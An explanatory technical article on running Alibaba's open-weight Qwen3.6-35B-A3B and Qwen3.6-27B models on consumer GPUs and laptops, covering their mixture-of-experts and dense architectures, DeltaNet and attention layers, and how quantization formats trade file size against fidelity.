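# Running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B on consumer GPUs and laptops

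## The two models and what running them locally means

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B are large language models that the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released as free downloads in April 2026. Both accept text, images and video, and Alibaba promotes them mainly for writing and repairing software. Running them locally means running them on the user's own computer, where they can work without any contact with Alibaba. In compressed form, either model fits on a single consumer graphics card or a well-equipped laptop.

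### What the download contains

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters (the terms are interchangeable here), whose values are set during training. To produce text, software uses these numbers and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In *64 posts tagged “qwen”* (2026), the Qwen pages of his weblog, programmer Simon Willison describes asking Qwen3.6-27B for a drawing in SVG, a format that represents pictures as code. The output was 4,444 tokens long and took just under three minutes to generate.

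The parameter count largely determines the file size. Qwen3.6-27B has about 27 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the full download is 55.6GB. Willison used a 16.8GB quantized version, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Without quantization, no consumer graphics card could hold the whole model.

Most of the best-known models exist only on their developers' servers. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI send text and get text back, but never handle the weights. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. The files for these two are on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and on ModelScope, which the Qwen team recommends to people who cannot reach Hugging Face. Alibaba calls both models "fully open-source", which overstates what it released. According to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, the repository holds weights and configuration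 files. It does not include the training data, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on.

Both models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, modify and redistribute the files, including commercially. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF* lists this licence for the 27B model, and NVIDIA's catalogue entry *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* describes the other model as ready for commercial or non-commercial use. Anyone who redistributes the files must include the licence text and existing notices, and mark the files they changed. The grant is irrevocable, so a downloaded copy stays usable whatever Alibaba decides about later models.

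Developers have used the right to modify these models to publish compressed versions, and Hugging Face counts 311 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The main version from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, had about 1.6 million downloads in a single month, according to Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one person may fetch several sizes and automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but plainly more than a few hundred people use these models.

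### Local and hosted use

When a developer uses a hosted model, their computer sends the prompt over the internet to the provider's machines, which run the model, and the provider charges by the token. Alibaba's current flagship, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 per million tokens sent and $4.50 per million tokens received, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

In a local run, a program such as llama.cpp loads the weights into the computer's own memory and opens a network address on that computer. Other software sends requests there in the format that OpenAI's servers use. Qwen's instructions set the access key, which normally identifies a paying account, to "EMPTY". A program written for a hosted model can therefore often switch to a local one by changing little more than the address. The owner, rather than a hosting company, then has to buy the hardware, choose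 a compressed version of the model that fits it, decide how much text the model should handle, and wait when the machine is slow.

A model with open weights can still run on someone else's servers. Alibaba also serves Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from its own data centres under the name Qwen3.6-Flash. In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud explains how to use the model with three coding programs, but all three sets of instructions connect the program to Alibaba's servers, where use is metered.

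Those three programs (OpenClaw, Qwen Code and Anthropic's Claude Code) turn a model into a coding agent. A language model by itself only produces text, but these programs, called harnesses, let it open files, run commands, see the results and continue until it finishes the task or gives up. Agents use far more tokens than a chat does, because each file they open and each error message they trigger becomes further input.

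The context window limits how much text a model can take into account at once. For both Qwen3.6 models it is 262,144 tokens, which is roughly 200,000 English words, or about one long novel. A longer context takes more memory, so a home computer may not have room for all of it. Qwen suggests a smaller window to people who run out of memory, but advises keeping at least 128,000 tokens so that the model's long reasoning still works properly. Willison's settings for the drawing allowed 65,536 tokens, about half that minimum. This was ample for a single picture but would be limiting for an agent working through a large project.

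### Why there are two of them

The models are close in size but quite different in design. Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, which means it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, which means it divides much of its network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token. It has 35 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active at a time (the "A3B" in its name).

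Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs more memory than a 3-billion-parameter model, even though it has only 3 billion active parameters per token. All 35 billion parameters must be accessible because the next token may use different experts. The design does reduce computation. Qwen3.6-27B, the dense model, uses roughly nine times as many parameters per token, although its file is smaller.

The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* calls the dense model easier to run, and Alibaba makes a similar point about deployment. That may well be right for a company setting up servers, since the software doesn't have to manage routing between experts. A laptop owner could reasonably disagree, because the dense model does nine times as much work per token and so takes longer to respond.

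### The releases in order

The Qwen team releases new models every few months and reuses the same sizes, so the names are easy to confuse. Alibaba has also alternated between publishing weights and keeping models on its servers.

| Date in 2026 | Model | How Alibaba released it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open weights |
| 24 February | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-27B | Open weights |
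| 2 March | Qwen3.5-9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B | Open weights |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Servers only |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open weights |
| 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Servers only |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | Servers only |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Open weights, with licence limits |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Open weights |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Servers only |
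| 3 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open weights |

The dates for the open models up to August come from Qwen's list on GitHub. One secondary account dates the first Qwen3.6 release to 2 April, when Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced Qwen3.6-Plus, but no open weights were available to download until two weeks later. The model card for Qwen3.6-27B describes it as the first open-weight Qwen3.6 model, although the 35B-A3B had come out six days earlier. The sentence is probably left over from the 35B-A3B's card.

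In April, Alibaba openly released only the smaller Qwen3.6 models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus* presents the model as a hosted service with a context window of a million tokens, and promises smaller open versions within days. Alibaba also previewed a stronger model, Qwen3.6-Max, which Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* labels proprietary. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) dates the preview to 20 April. People who run Qwen3.6 at home are therefore not running its strongest version. Two months earlier, even the flagship of the Qwen3.5 series, with 397 billion parameters, was open.

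*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* treated the change as part of a broader shift at Alibaba from open to closed models, which looked right in May. But in August Alibaba published the weights of a Max-class model with 2.4 trillion parameters, although on stricter terms than Qwen3.8-27B, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. It then released Qwen4-Max in November without weights. The policy on large models has changed direction too often to predict. This hardly matters for home users, since a model of 2.4 trillion parameters is far too big for them and the supply of small ones has been steady. Alibaba has released 27B and 35B-A3B models three times each in 2026.

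The two Qwen3.6 models are no longer the newest of their size. Qwen3.8-27B replaced the dense model, Qwen3.6-27B, after less than four months. Qwen4-35B-A3B, also under Apache 2.0, replaces the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that its context window is more than a million tokens. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* explains that the 35 billion parameters in the name exclude a lookup table of word pairs and triples, which has another 20 billion parameters and can stay in ordinary memory or on disk. As of 5 December, Qwen4-35B-A3B has been public for only two days, while the Qwen3.6 models have been in use for more than seven months since their April release, so there is much more evidence about what they are like to work with.

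### The machines people own

Memory determines which of these models a computer can run. A graphics card has its own memory, VRAM, which its processor can read much faster than the rest of the computer's memory, and the owner cannot add more. Among Nvidia's consumer cards, the RTX 3060 has 12GB, many mid-range cards have 16GB, the RTX 3090 and 4090 have 24GB, and the RTX 5090 has 32GB. A model too large for the card can also use the computer's main memory, but it runs more slowly. InsiderLLM ran Qwen4-35B-A3B this way on a 12GB card in a machine with 32GB of main memory. Apple's laptops have unified memory, which the processor and graphics hardware share, so most of it can go to a model. The relevant configurations have 32GB to 128GB, and Willison's weblog mentions experiments on MacBooks with 48, 96 and 128GB. Willison considers 27 billion parameters "an excellent size" for a reasonably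 specced laptop.

These limits can be stretched, but the result may be of little use to a programmer. In March 2026, Dan Woods ran the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 flagship on a MacBook with 48GB of memory by reading experts from the laptop's drive as each token needed them. It generated more than five tokens a second, but the model was compressed so heavily that it could no longer call tools reliably, which made it nearly useless as a coding agent. A less compressed version fixed that problem and ran at 4.36 tokens a second. Someone else ran the same model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

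Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, published in April, states that the new model beats the company's earlier 397-billion-parameter flagship on every major coding benchmark. The older model is an 807GB download, and the new one is 55.6GB before any compression. If the claim holds outside the benchmarks, coding ability that needed a server in February could run on a desktop computer by the end of April. But Alibaba chose its own earlier model for the headline comparison, and professional programmers mostly pay for frontier models, the strongest that any company offers at the time. Anthropic released one, Claude Opus 4.7, on the same day that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out. The comparison leaves open how much of such a model's usefulness for coding is possible on a machine one person owns.

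## How each model processes a token

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B both turn each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector starts as one row of an embedding table with 248,320 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary plus some padding. In the 35B-A3B, the vector has 2,048 numbers and goes through 40 layers, according to Alibaba's model card. In the 27B, it has 5,120 numbers and goes through 64 layers, according to the model card reproduced in Mirai Labs' *Mirai's Qwen3.6-27B Medium Quantization*.

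Each layer has two parts. A token mixer adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A feed-forward block then processes that vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, which keeps the contributions of early layers available to later ones. After the last layer, an output matrix gives every vocabulary entry a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

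The two models use the same kinds of token mixer in the same order. They differ mainly in the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights.

### Feed-forward blocks and experts

Each of the 27B's 64 layers has one large feed-forward block. Two matrices each expand the token's vector from 5,120 numbers to 17,408. The block passes one result through a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, multiplies it by the other number by number, and uses a third matrix to shrink the product back to 5,120. The three matrices contain 3 × 5,120 × 17,408 weights, or about 267 million per layer, and every token uses all of them.

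The 35B-A3B instead has 256 small blocks in each layer. These are the experts, and each has the same three-matrix form with a width of only 512. A small extra matrix, the router, selects the experts for each token. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, an unofficial diagram of the model, shows the steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of 2,048 × 256 weights, which gives one score per expert.
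2. A function called softmax turns the 256 scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. The router keeps the eight largest shares and rescales them so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The eight selected experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its share.

For example, if the eight largest shares add up to 0.4, the output of an expert with a share of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25. A ninth expert, the shared expert, processes every token without going through the router. In vLLM's *qwen3 5 moe* code, a separate gate scales this expert's output.

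Each layer has its own router and experts, so a token goes through 40 separate selections and uses 320 of the model's 10,240 routed experts. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or Python, and any division of labour develops during training. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts during training, the others learn little. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 Moe* (2026), the configuration reference for this architecture, therefore includes a penalty for uneven routing.

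A model can benefit from having many more experts than it uses for each token. Alibaba tested this on Qwen3-Next, an earlier model with the same overall design and 512 experts per layer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that prediction error in training fell steadily as the team added experts while keeping the number in use fixed. This improvement has almost no drawback in a data centre, but it is less attractive on a home computer because the idle experts still take up memory.

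### Where the three billion active parameters are

Each expert has 3 × 2,048 × 512 weights, or about 3.1 million. With 256 routed experts in each of 40 layers, the routed experts hold 32.2 billion weights, more than nine-tenths of the model. In every layer, each token uses eight routed experts and the shared expert, for a total of 9 × 40 × 3.1 million, or about 1.1 billion weights. This is well below the 3 billion active weights that "A3B" in the model's name refers to.

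The rest is outside the experts. The table lists the number of weights in billions, calculated from the dimensions on the model cards. It excludes the parts used for image processing and multi-token prediction.

| Part | 35B-A3B, stored | 35B-A3B, used per token | 27B, stored | 27B, used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 32.2 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Shared experts and routers | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – |
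| Ordinary feed-forward blocks | – | – | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet mixers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Gated attention mixers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Embedding table | 0.5 | one row | 1.3 | one row |
| Output matrix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 34.7 | 2.9 | 26.9 | 25.6 |

The totals agree well with the names of both models. In the 35B-A3B, the DeltaNet mixers use about as many weights per token as the eight routed experts. The output matrix adds another half a billion, because the model uses all of it to score the entire vocabulary for each new token. The embedding table is just as large, but the software looks up only one row per token.

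### Attention and the KV cache

In every group of four layers, three mix tokens with Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses gated attention. The 35B-A3B repeats this group 10 times and the 27B repeats it 16 times. Both models use DeltaNet because attention, the older method, needs more compute and memory on long contexts.

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to make three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better:

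output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the new token's query, K and V are the stacked keys and values of all the tokens so far, and d is the length of a key, which is 256 in both models. As in the router, softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a manageable range.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The software can therefore compute them once and keep them in memory, in the KV cache. Without this cache, the software would have to process the whole text again for every new token. The software cannot safely discard any entries, because a later query may match any of the keys. For example, a coding agent may need the exact name of a function from a file it opened 50,000 tokens earlier.

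Attention runs as several parallel heads, each with its own queries. Both models limit the size of the cache by having several heads share each set of keys and values. The 35B-A3B has 16 query heads in each attention layer but only two sets of keys and values, so each token adds 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 numbers per layer, or 10,240 over the ten attention layers. The 27B has 24 query heads and four sets, so each token adds 32,768 numbers over its 16 attention layers. The dense 27B's cache therefore grows 3.2 times as fast, although the model has fewer parameters.

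The "gated" in gated attention refers to a filter on the output. The layer uses the token's current vector to compute gate values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the attention output by them:

gated output = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

Y is the attention output, X is the token's vector on entering the layer, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication number by number. The equations in *SlimQwen* (2026), a paper on shrinking Qwen models, use one gate value per head, but the unofficial diagram of the 35B-A3B shows a query matrix of double width, which leaves room for a separate gate value for each number in the output.

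Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of the idea at Qwen and found that a gate in this position worked best. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture of experts, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76. It also cut the share of attention going to the first token of the text from 46.7% to 4.8%. The share was probably so high without the gate because softmax weights must add up to 1 even when nothing earlier is relevant. The gated model also performed better after the team extended its context window to 128,000 tokens, scoring 58.8 on a test of long-text retrieval against 31.7 for the ungated one. For coding agents, which fill long contexts, this matters more than the small gain in perplexity.

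### Gated DeltaNet

A Gated DeltaNet layer does not keep a list of earlier tokens. Each of its heads has a single matrix, called the state, which the layer updates with every token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define the update as:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

- Sₜ is the state after token number t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the state before it. In both Qwen3.6 models it has 128 rows and 128 columns.
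- kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value, each a column of 128 numbers. The layer scales keys to length 1.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column into a row, so that vₜ kₜᵀ is a matrix of the same size as the state.
- αₜ is the decay, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives.
- βₜ is the writing strength, also between 0 and 1.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.

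The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by the token's query: oₜ = Sₜ qₜ. It uses learned weights to compute αₜ, βₜ and the three vectors from the text, so the text determines what the layer keeps and drops.

The same equation is easier to follow when rearranged:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The layer first fades the whole state by multiplying it by αₜ. It then looks up what the faded state returns for the new key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes a fraction βₜ of the difference back. For example, using single numbers in place of vectors, suppose the state returns 10 for some key and the new value is 4. With a decay αₜ of 0.9, the 10 fades to 9. The difference is −5, and with a writing strength βₜ of 0.5 the layer writes half of it, so the state now returns 6.5. With a writing strength of 1, the new value would completely replace the old one and the state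 would return 4.

This correction is the "delta" in the name. Simpler versions of linear attention, the family DeltaNet belongs to, only add vₜ kₜᵀ at each token, so old and new values accumulate under the same key. The delta rule changes one association at a time, which is too slow when a text moves on to something unrelated. A decay near 0 clears the state in one step.

Yang and colleagues tested both mechanisms in models of 1.3 billion parameters by hiding a number in long essays and testing whether the models could retrieve it. At 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet retrieved the number 92.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for Mamba2, which has decay but no delta rule, and 18.6% for DeltaNet, which lacks decay. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's rate fell to 29.6%.

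A drop like that is hard to avoid, because the state remains a 128 × 128 matrix however many tokens the model has processed. A head can keep at most 128 values under completely distinct keys, and beyond that they begin to interfere with one another. The 35B-A3B has 32 such states in each of its 30 DeltaNet layers, or 15.7 million numbers in total. Its ten attention layers store more than that after 1,536 tokens. With a full context window of 262,144 tokens, they store about 2.7 billion numbers, roughly 170 times as many as the DeltaNet layers.

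A DeltaNet layer does the same amount of work for every token, while an attention layer has more keys to compare as the text gets longer. One practical drawback of the fixed state is that software cannot remove a single token from it, as it can from a KV cache, because the state blends all the tokens together. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on speeding up the reading of prompts, reports this problem with a smaller Qwen model.

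### Why the models use both

Alibaba Cloud describes linear attention as fast but weak at recall, and standard attention as computationally demanding. It reports that combining three DeltaNet layers with one attention layer consistently works better than using either kind alone. Yang and colleagues also found that hybrids did better on tasks that require finding facts in real documents. Their pure Gated DeltaNet model averaged 30.6, an attention-only model 37.0, and two hybrids 39.0 and 40.1. However, they cut the documents to 2,000 tokens, far less than a coding agent typically handles.

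In August 2026, four months after the Qwen3.6 release, the Qwen team published a larger comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The team trained three 25-billion-parameter models based on the Qwen3.5 architecture. The model with attention in every layer averaged 49.9 on nine benchmarks, and the hybrid, with DeltaNet in three of every four layers, averaged 53.8. The hybrid scored higher on every benchmark except EvalPlus, a coding test, where it scored 49.7 against 51.0. On the other coding test, MultiPL-E, it led 47.5 to 39.7.

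The more efficient design does not seem to reduce quality in general, and may even improve it. The Qwen team cautions that the comparison does not isolate what caused each gain. The training also used texts of at most 32,000 tokens. In a session of 150,000 tokens, recalling something near the beginning exactly probably depends on the attention layers, and the 35B-A3B has only ten of them.

### What changed from Qwen3.5

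Qwen3.6 uses the same architecture as Qwen3.5. Qwen's card for the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model lists the same layers, widths, heads and experts as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The quantized files on Unsloth's page for the 27B carry the architecture label "qwen35". LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) notes that Qwen kept the combination of Gated DeltaNet and gated attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The difference between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.5 must therefore be in the values of the weights, which come from training.

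One user on Hugging Face noticed this and asked whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is just Qwen3.5 with more post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Alibaba lists both pre-training and post-training on the model card, but doesn't say whether it started again from scratch. It does name two improvements. The first is better work as a coding agent, especially on web interfaces and whole code repositories. The second is that the new models are trained to use the reasoning they wrote out before earlier answers. By default, the software drops this reasoning once the user sends another message, but a developer can keep it, which can save an agent from working out the same things twice.

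Qwen's own test scores are consistent with extra post-training. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks, the 35B-A3B's score rose from 40.5 to 51.5 and the 27B's from 41.6 to 59.3. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, neither model's score changed by more than 0.1 points. New pre-training would probably have changed the knowledge scores too, but this is a guess based on the pattern of scores.

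### Memory needed and weights read

The 35B-A3B needs more memory than the 27B but reads only about a ninth as many weights per token. The computer has to read those weights from memory for each new token, so this difference greatly affects speed.

The mixture of experts has a smaller advantage when the model reads a prompt, because the software processes many tokens together and different tokens use different experts. If the experts were selected at random, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer. Each token still requires little calculation, but the computer has to fetch almost the whole model for each batch.

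The count also suggests how to fit the 35B-A3B on a small graphics card. Only about 2.4 billion of its weights lie outside the routed experts, and every token uses all of these except the embedding table. An owner can keep them in VRAM and leave the experts in slower main memory, since each expert handles only one token in 32 on average. The 27B has no such rarely used weights, so any layers that do not fit on the card slow down every token, and its owner has a stronger reason to shrink the weights.

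## How quantization shrinks the weights, and what it costs in quality

Quantization shrinks Qwen3.6-27B from 55.6GB to 16.8GB in the version Willison used, labelled Q4_K_M. That averages 5 bits for each of the language model's 26.9 billion weights, down from 16. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values, so the smaller model's probabilities differ slightly from the original's. Most of the differences are harmless, but a few could break a program, and the usual averages don't reliably distinguish these from the harmless ones.

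### Rounding a block of weights

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, from 0 to 15. Quantization software divides the weights into blocks and gives each block its own minimum m and step size s, usually called the scale. It stores each weight w as a code, and the program that runs the model later uses the code to rebuild an approximate weight:

code = round((w − m) / s)

rebuilt weight = m + s × code

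Suppose the weights in a block of eight range from −0.140 to 0.310. Sixteen evenly spaced values have 15 gaps between them, so the scale, which is the size of each gap, is (0.310 + 0.140) / 15 = 0.03.

| Weight | (w − m) / s | Code | Rebuilt weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.140 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.140 | 0 |
| −0.091 | 1.63 | 2 | −0.080 | +0.011 |
| −0.062 | 2.60 | 3 | −0.050 | +0.012 |
| 0.008 | 4.93 | 5 | 0.010 | +0.002 |
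| 0.075 | 7.17 | 7 | 0.070 | −0.005 |
| 0.121 | 8.70 | 9 | 0.130 | +0.009 |
| 0.204 | 11.47 | 11 | 0.190 | −0.014 |
| 0.310 | 15.00 | 15 | 0.310 | 0 |

No error exceeds half a step, or 0.015. The errors also partly cancel when a layer multiplies the weights by its inputs and adds up the products. If all eight inputs are 1, the original weights give 0.425 and the rebuilt ones give 0.440, a difference of 0.015. If the errors all had the same sign, the difference would be 0.053.

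A single unusually large weight reduces the precision of its whole block. If the largest weight were 1.360, the step would grow to 0.1, and 0.008 would come back as −0.040, with the wrong sign. Smaller blocks limit how many weights are affected, but every block needs its own scale and minimum. Storing these as two 16-bit numbers would add 4 bits per weight in a block of eight, doubling the size, but only 1 bit per weight in a block of 32.

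### K-quants, importance matrices and dynamic quants

The K in Q4_K_M stands for K-quants, the standard formats in llama.cpp, which save space by quantizing the scales as well as the weights. A Q4_K "superblock" holds 256 weights in eight blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole superblock convert these to their real sizes. That makes 256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 2 × 16 = 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, as Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) also reports. The last letter, here M for "medium", indicates how many of the model's matrices stay at higher precision, as Migdał explains in *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*. These matrices raise the average for the 27B from 4.5 bits per weight to 5.

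Plain rounding treats all weights alike, but an error does more harm where the layer's inputs are usually large. An error of 0.014 on a weight whose input is typically 10 changes the result as much as an error of 0.14 on a weight whose input is 1. Many publishers first run sample text through the original model and record the size of the inputs to each part of each matrix. The software uses this record, called an importance matrix, to choose scales that keep errors small on the weights that matter most. According to the *GGUF quantization guide*, this helps most at 3 bits and below. The choice of sample text also matters. Unsloth uses long chats and tool calls, while most others use short passages resembling Wikipedia.

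Unsloth's dynamic quants, which have "UD" in their names, also vary the number of bits from matrix to matrix. Unsloth chose these numbers by testing 121 configurations of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same architecture as its Qwen3.6 successor. Quantizing the two matrices that expand the vector in each expert to 3 bits did little harm, and the one that shrinks it again was slightly more sensitive. Low precision did much more harm in the attention matrices and the output matrices of the DeltaNet layers.

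This is convenient for the 35B-A3B, because the experts hold more than nine-tenths of its weights and the token mixers less than 4%. Storing all the mixers at 8 bits instead of 4 adds only about 0.65GB. In the 27B, the mixers hold 7.3 billion weights, so doing the same adds about 3.7GB, which is a lot on a 24GB card.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

The 16 values in the worked example are evenly spaced. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, and MXFP4, an industry standard, use 4-bit floating-point numbers instead. Each code represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by the scale of its block. These values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

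The two formats differ in their scales. NVFP4 gives every 16 weights an 8-bit scale that isn't limited to powers of two, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. MXFP4 gives every 32 weights a scale that must be a power of two, for a total of 4.25 bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.310. NVFP4 can use a scale of about 0.0517 and store the weight as 6, which multiplies back to 0.310. MXFP4 has to use 0.0625. The weight is 4.96 times that scale, and the nearest value the format can store is 4, so 0.310 becomes 0.250.

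Unsloth found MXFP4 much worse than Q4_K on many matrices and dropped it from its dynamic GGUF files. NVFP4 is attractive mainly for its speed on Nvidia's recent Blackwell cards, which multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. Its files can still be large. Migdał lists Unsloth's NVFP4 version of the 27B at 23.3GB, well above the size of Q4_K_M, and Nvidia's own at 21.9GB.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

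Two measures of quantization damage are common, and both use an existing text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts that text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. A perplexity of 5 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

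Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the quantized model with the original at each position:

divergence = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the original model's probability for that token and q is the quantized model's. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original splits its probability 90% to 10% between two tokens and the quantized model splits it 80% to 20%, the divergence is 0.037. If the quantized model splits it 10% to 90% instead, the divergence is 1.76.

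Perplexity, where lower is better, can improve even when quantization makes a model worse. In the *Qwen3.6 27B quantization benchmark* (2026), an independent comparison of GGUF files, the 3-bit Q3_K_M had a perplexity of 6.45 and the 8-bit Q8_0 had 6.57. But the 3-bit file's mean divergence from the original model was about six times as high, at 0.129 against 0.020. Probably by chance, its rounding errors made the words in the test passages more likely. In the same benchmark, Q4_K_M had the same most likely token as the original at 94.2% of positions.

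KL divergence also depends on the test text, so results from different tests are hard to compare. Unsloth reports a mean of 0.0227 for one of its 27B files. *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* (2026), an independent test on a MacBook, got 0.0592 for the file of the same name using Wikipedia text, which is fairly easy. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* uses code, chats, tool calls and documents of up to 30,000 tokens, and localbench warns that this makes its figures higher than usual.

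### What a steady average can hide

Unsloth's *Qwen3.6* guide gives both measures for versions of the 27B in the format used by MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. The last column is the 99.9th percentile of divergence, so one position in a thousand diverges at least that much.

| Label | File size | Perplexity | Median divergence | Mean divergence | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
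| 8-bit | 34.7GB | 4.812 | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.192 |
| 6-bit | 30.5GB | 4.809 | 0.0007 | 0.0037 | 0.343 |
| 4-bit | 26.2GB | 4.821 | 0.0053 | 0.0227 | 2.339 |
| NVFP4 | 26.2GB | 4.843 | 0.0087 | 0.0325 | 3.693 |
| MXFP4 | 25.6GB | 4.902 | 0.0153 | 0.0479 | 4.035 |
| 3-bit | 24.1GB | 4.976 | 0.0223 | 0.0734 | 5.529 |

From 8-bit to 4-bit, perplexity rises by only 0.2%, but the 99.9th percentile of divergence from the original model rises twelvefold. If the original model gives a token a probability of nearly 100%, a divergence of 0.192 means the quantized model still gives that token 83%. At 2.339 it gives the token about 10%, and at 5.529 about 0.4%.

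Such errors barely affect perplexity because they are rare. If a model's probability for the correct token falls from 99% to 0.5% at one position in a thousand and stays the same elsewhere, a perplexity of 4.812 rises to 4.838, or by about half a percent. Chance improvements at other positions can cancel even that increase, as they apparently did for the 6-bit file, whose perplexity is slightly lower than the 8-bit file's. An unlikely word may do no harm in prose, but a wrong variable name in code can stop the program from running.

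The labels in this table are misleading, because the 26.2GB "4-bit" file has nearly 8 bits per weight. *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* lists 8-bit storage for this file's attention mixers, embedding table and output matrix. The file sizes add up almost exactly if the DeltaNet mixers stay at 16 bits and only the feed-forward blocks change from the 8-bit row to the 4-bit and 3-bit rows. The table therefore shows the effect of storing only the feed-forward blocks more coarsely, and its 4-bit row probably shows less quality loss than a 16.8GB file would have. In the independent test, a plain 4-bit MLX file of 16.1GB had a mean divergence of 0.113, about twice that of Unsloth's "4-bit" file. A plain 6-bit file of 22.8GB had a mean divergence of only 0.029, so it was both smaller than Unsloth's file and closer to the original model.

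Unsloth reports that its GGUF versions of the 35B-A3B have the lowest mean divergence in 21 of 22 sizes. It distributes the files it measures, so independent checks are useful. In the *Qwen3.6 27B quantization benchmark*, Unsloth's files also had the lowest divergence of the 4-bit files compared. But Unsloth has also argued that the measure can mislead, citing a case where its own file had higher divergence than another file but did better on a coding benchmark. Divergence may usually track quality and still mislead in some cases. *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 pairs of quantized models and found that divergence ranked 82% of the pairs in the same order as accuracy did.

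### Whether errors add up in a long session

If one token position in a thousand has a large error, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens will have about a hundred of them. *Mix-Quant* (2026), a paper on using lower precision only for reading prompts, argues that such errors accumulate. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a wrong one can affect everything after it. An agent can then take a wrong action based on that text and move further from its goal.

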